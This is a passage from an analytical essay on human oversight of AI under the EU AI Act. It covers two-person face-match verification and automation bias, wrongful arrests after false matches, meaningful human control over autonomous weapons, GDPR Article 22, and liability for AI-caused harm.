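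Matching faces is harder when software has chosen the candidates. In a 2015 study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. They made errors in more than half of the cases with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did as badly as students, but specialist facial examiners with intensive training did about 20 percentage points better. A deployer should therefore not treat job experience as proof of the "necessary competence" in Article 14(5). A face-matching test would be much better evidence.

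John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin studied the effect of seeing an earlier verdict in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged each pair to be the same or different. The verdicts did not change how well the volunteers could tell matching pairs from different ones, but a verdict of "same" made them more likely to call any pair a match. The effect was as strong when the verdict supposedly came from a person as from a computer. This suggests that the first reviewer's approval can influence the second as much as the software's result does, although the study did not measure the correlation between two reviewers.

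Some algorithms now match faces better than most people, but human checks can still help. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging those of two examiners. A likely reason is that people and algorithms make different mistakes. But the examiners judged the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a reviewer who starts from a reported match loses some of the advantage of combining the two.

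### What "separately" has to mean

The Act does not define "separately", but it should mean that each reviewer reaches a judgement without knowing the other's. The recital's remark about automatic logs gives some support to the weakest reading, which requires only that two people each log in and press a button. On that reading, the check would count even if the second reviewer only glanced at a screen showing a 97 per cent score and a colleague's approval. The rule exists to catch false matches, and such a check would catch few that the first reviewer had missed.

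A provider could build most of this into the system:

- The system hides each reviewer's verdict until both have entered one.
- Neither reviewer sees the similarity score or the candidate's rank before deciding.
- The second reviewer's queue includes some matches that the first rejected. Otherwise the fact that a match is in the queue reveals that the first reviewer approved it.
- Where the deployer has several pictures of the person, the reviewers start from different ones.

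The recital allows the operator to be one of the two reviewers, but the operator may have chosen the search picture and will often have seen the score. When the operator is a reviewer, the other reviewer should not have seen the score or the operator's verdict, and should not be the operator's subordinate.

Hiding scores and verdicts does not help with lookalikes, since the same picture may mislead two careful reviewers. One of them should therefore check something other than the face, such as a tattoo, the person's height or their location at the time. The Act allows this, because it requires two people to verify the identification but does not limit them to comparing faces.

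A deployer can also measure the correlation with the kind of experiment that Langer and colleagues describe. Suppose testers plant 200 false matches and each reviewer accepts 40, including 24 that both accept. Then *p* is 0.2, the joint rate is 0.12, and *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. Independent reviewers would both accept only about eight of the false matches, so the second check would be much less useful than it appears.

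### Arrests after a false match

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. As Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that June, software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph, and the state police had passed on the result as a lead. A security contractor who had seen the video, but not the theft itself, then picked him out of six photographs. Her identification rested on the same evidence as the software's match, although it looked like a second confirmation. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.

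American police have continued to make such arrests. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey's (2026) *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that police there treated the software's candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest, when they should have treated them as leads for an independent investigation. We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody has published how many searches the police made or how many of the resulting arrests were correct.

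In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify him as a cheque fraudster. Police jailed Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective is liable. Osorio also alleges that the police department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

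A second officer might not have helped Osorio. If Osorio resembled the man in the bank's pictures, that officer could easily have made the same mistake as the software. Finding out where Osorio had been that day would have cleared him.

The AI Act contains a rule similar to the judge's. Police may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on a remote biometric match, and states cannot use the exception in Article 14(5) to avoid this rule. In a state that has used the exception, the rule is the main remaining safeguard specific to face matches. Its strength depends on how "solely" is interpreted. A police force could argue that an officer who looked at the two pictures and agreed with the software had added a human judgement, so the arrest did not rest solely on the match. Courts should reject that argument unless the officer had some evidence besides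 the two pictures.

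## Human responsibility as the purpose of control

Whether it matters who decides on an arrest depends on what human control is for. A police officer who glances at two pictures and agrees with the software takes part in the arrest that follows, but has hardly decided on it. If the software is right, who decided may seem unimportant.

### Law, accountability and the decision to kill

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three ethical objections to autonomous weapons. The practical objection is that machines of the near future cannot make the distinctions that the law of war requires, such as telling a fighter from a civilian. Better sensors could answer this objection. The second objection is that when such a weapon kills unlawfully, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. The third, a moral objection raised by the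 Holy See among others, is that a machine should not control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced it is.

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the moral objection to machines that target people by themselves. They warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

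The ICRC wants to ban such weapons and, in its working paper from the same month, argues mainly on legal grounds. It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which the weapons would not seriously endanger people the law protects, including wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces or terrorists would use them. Elsewhere, the ICRC adds that only humans can recognise the intrinsic value of other humans, an objection that would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly.

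The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS also gave most weight to the law. It mentioned ethics only once, in a request for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command.

Article 14(2) of the AI Act gives human oversight a single aim, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not mention responsibility, or decisions that only a person should make. Civilian AI also raises these issues. The philosopher Linda Eggert identified problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility in the debate on lethal AI, and Wilson and colleagues recognise all three in healthcare and finance.

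### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a form of control that keeps people responsible without requiring someone to approve every action. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but their way of deciding is someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

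The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon must detect children and change its behaviour accordingly. Having been right so far is not enough, so the software that distinguished armed trucks from civilian ones by the mud on the road would fail this condition.

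The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will be held responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone acted in good faith.

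Responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Likewise, a commander can be responsible for an attack that a weapon carries out hours after launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the account's uncomfortable implication that an indiscriminate weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants. The weapon tracks the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and responsibility traces straight to the commander. Control in this sense ensures that someone is responsible for an attack, even when the attack is wrong.

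Article 14 covers about half of the tracing condition. It requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, but it does not require anyone to understand that they will have to answer for what the system does.

### An argument that oversight is not enough

Suppose software at a benefits office decides who is too ill to work. Its decisions go out every evening unless an official changes them, and the official can open any file. One evening it stops the payments of a man with a spinal injury, and nobody has opened his file. A critic might argue:

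1. A grave decision about a person must be attributable to someone who judged that person's case.
2. An overseer who may intervene but need not has not judged the case.
3. Oversight alone is therefore not enough for grave decisions.

The first premise explains why this seems wrong even if the software is right about the man's health: nobody decided that he could work.

One objection is that responsibility does not require anyone to judge the individual case. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the manager who introduced the software can be responsible for its decisions, provided the manager understood the software and knew who would have to answer for it. This gives the man someone to blame, but supporters of the premise think he is also owed someone who considered his situation.

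A more serious objection is that the premise would rule out too much. Gunners who shell a trench kill soldiers nobody has considered individually. The ICRC's proposed ban would still allow autonomous strikes on tanks, which have people inside. A pension office can refuse an applicant for being under the pension age without anyone considering the applicant's life.

The premise is more plausible if it applies only to rules that require assessing the individual, such as whether someone is "too ill to work", and not to rules such as an age limit. In war, it would then usually require someone to have judged the attack rather than each person it might kill. A commander who releases a weapon over a small area for 20 minutes could meet that requirement, but it would be much harder to meet with a weapon that searches a whole province for days.

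The second premise is false as it stands. Baum and Laux call a person's involvement constitutive if the process needs their approval (a "gate") and corrective if they can only interrupt it (a "switch"). An official who reads the man's file carefully and lets the decision stand has judged his case, even though the official's involvement is only corrective. Baum and Laux point out that such an official is not idle, since they would have stopped a faulty decision. Conversely, an official who must approve every decision but clicks without reading is constitutively involved but has judged nothing.

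A corrected premise would be that a rule that only requires people to be able to intervene does not ensure that anyone judges a particular case. This is true of Article 14, apart from the two-person rule in paragraph 5. The argument then supports the narrower conclusion that, if a grave decision calls for individual judgement, the law has to require that judgement in addition to oversight. A duty to click "approve" will not ensure that anyone exercises such judgement.

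Baum and Laux define human oversight as a corrective role. The two-person rule, the only part of Article 14 that requires a human judgement in every case, does not fit this definition. Nobody may act on a face match unless two reviewers confirm it, so their involvement is constitutive rather than corrective.

Even an official who reads every file may not be judging independently. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. They describe a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that it shapes what she recognises as danger, even when she overrides it. An official who learned what "too ill to work" means from the software's past decisions would be in a similar position. Where frontline staff cannot judge independently of the system, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person who reviews patterns across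 many decisions.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions, is closer to the critic's first premise than Article 14 is. Baum and Laux find it natural to read Article 22 as requiring constitutive involvement, but they think well-run oversight under Article 14 may protect people better, because an employee who approves everything could satisfy the wording of Article 22. Regulators and scholars have narrowed that difference by rejecting token reviews.

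The two rules can give different results, as in the case of the man with the spinal injury. Nobody took part in the decision about him, so it was probably solely automated under Article 22. The official could have opened his file and overridden the software, so the system may still comply with Article 14.

Article 22 does not always require human judgement either, since it permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A benefits office would probably rely on a law, so the man's right to a human decision would depend on that law's safeguards.

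Wilson and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an organisation adds a human to the process and the people affected lose the protection of Article 22 without learning what that human does. Article 86 of the AI Act partly remedies this by letting people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions with serious consequences, and the main elements of those decisions, even if a human took part.

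Recital 61 is the closest the Act comes to reserving a decision for people. Under it, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This resembles the moral objection to autonomous weapons, but it covers only the courts, and a recital creates no duty of its own.

### A system that never makes a mistake

The practical objection to autonomous weapons would not apply to one that never struck anyone or anything the law protects. Accountability would also be less of a problem, because there would be no unlawful strikes to answer for. The moral objection would remain, and many defenders of meaningful human control would still oppose the weapon.

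Requiring human crews can lead to more civilian deaths when an autonomous weapon would make fewer mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes, human crews would mistakenly hit 20 vehicles carrying civilians and the weapon would hit none. Anyone who insists on human crews has to explain to the families in those vehicles why it mattered so much who decided.

The best answer is that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a weapon that made no legal mistakes could have killed him. Losing the chance of such mercy matters, but it is hard to see how that loss could outweigh 20 vehicles full of civilians. The argument is stronger where the machine is only slightly more accurate than people,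 or where no civilians are nearby.

Some defenders of meaningful human control could accept the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly leave open the possibility that highly autonomous weapons could meet their conditions, if armies confined them to suitable operations and someone understood and answered for them. Others would reject the thought experiment. Commanders must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and reasonable commanders disagree about the result, so nobody could certify that a weapon always makes this judgment correctly.

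If the benefits software never made a mistake, Article 14 would require little oversight, because the oversight is meant to reduce risks and must be proportionate to them. The overseer would still have to watch for misuse, such as the office running the software on people it was not designed to assess. A lawyer could also argue that fundamental rights include human dignity, and that a machine's judgement on a person's health violates dignity even when it is correct. But the abilities in paragraph 4 give that argument little support, because they help the overseer notice and correct problems, and an overseer with nothing to correct does not make the man's treatment more dignified.

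The weapons text has moved closer to Article 14 in this respect. According to Human Rights Watch, the July 2026 draft still required the chain of command to ensure that a human could assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties. Human Rights Watch reported after the September 2026 session that the new elements had dropped the ethical part. Control and human judgment now serve only to ensure compliance with the law, and the error-free weapon complies by definition. The dropped phrase was weak and would not have prohibited that weapon, but it would have given a commander a reason, within the text, to ask whether a lawful attack was also right.

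Supporters of the moral objection can still appeal to the preamble of the CCW, which places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether that clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

### Who takes the blame

Under part V of the December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) describes a growing shared understanding among states on this point. The Group kept measures on responsibility and accountability in the elements it adopted, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript.

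This principle rules out holding the machine responsible but does not identify the person who is. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots told the Group that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Criminal law partly supports this view. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, a conviction usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court may find it difficult to convict an operator who lacked them, and doing so would be unfair.

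The AI Act contains no such sentence, but its duties fall on providers and deployers, so a company cannot escape them by blaming its software. Whether an overseer who misses an error is personally liable depends on national law, not on the Act. Victims often sue the employer under national law, but the overseer may still face dismissal or, in serious cases, prosecution.

The overseer may then become what the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone". As a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

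In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Vasquez shared the blame because she could have watched the road, but the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

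Article 14 could produce similar outcomes because it requires the provider to enable the overseer to understand, override and stop the system. After an accident, both the provider and the employer can point to powers that the overseer failed to use. The tracing condition suggests examining earlier decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system allows them to do their duty, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. If an overseer had three seconds per case, the blame should normally go to whoever set that pace.

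In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law on compensation, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Wilson and colleagues argue that the proposal gave companies an incentive to claim that a human was in the loop, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The exclusion was narrower than this suggests, as it concerned harm from a person's own decision after the AI had only given advice. But a company could still have benefited from presenting its system as a mere adviser.

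The withdrawal removed that incentive along with the help for victims. Victims can still use national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if a defective product causes death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so if the software had been wrong about the man with the spinal injury, he could not use the directive to recover his missing payments.
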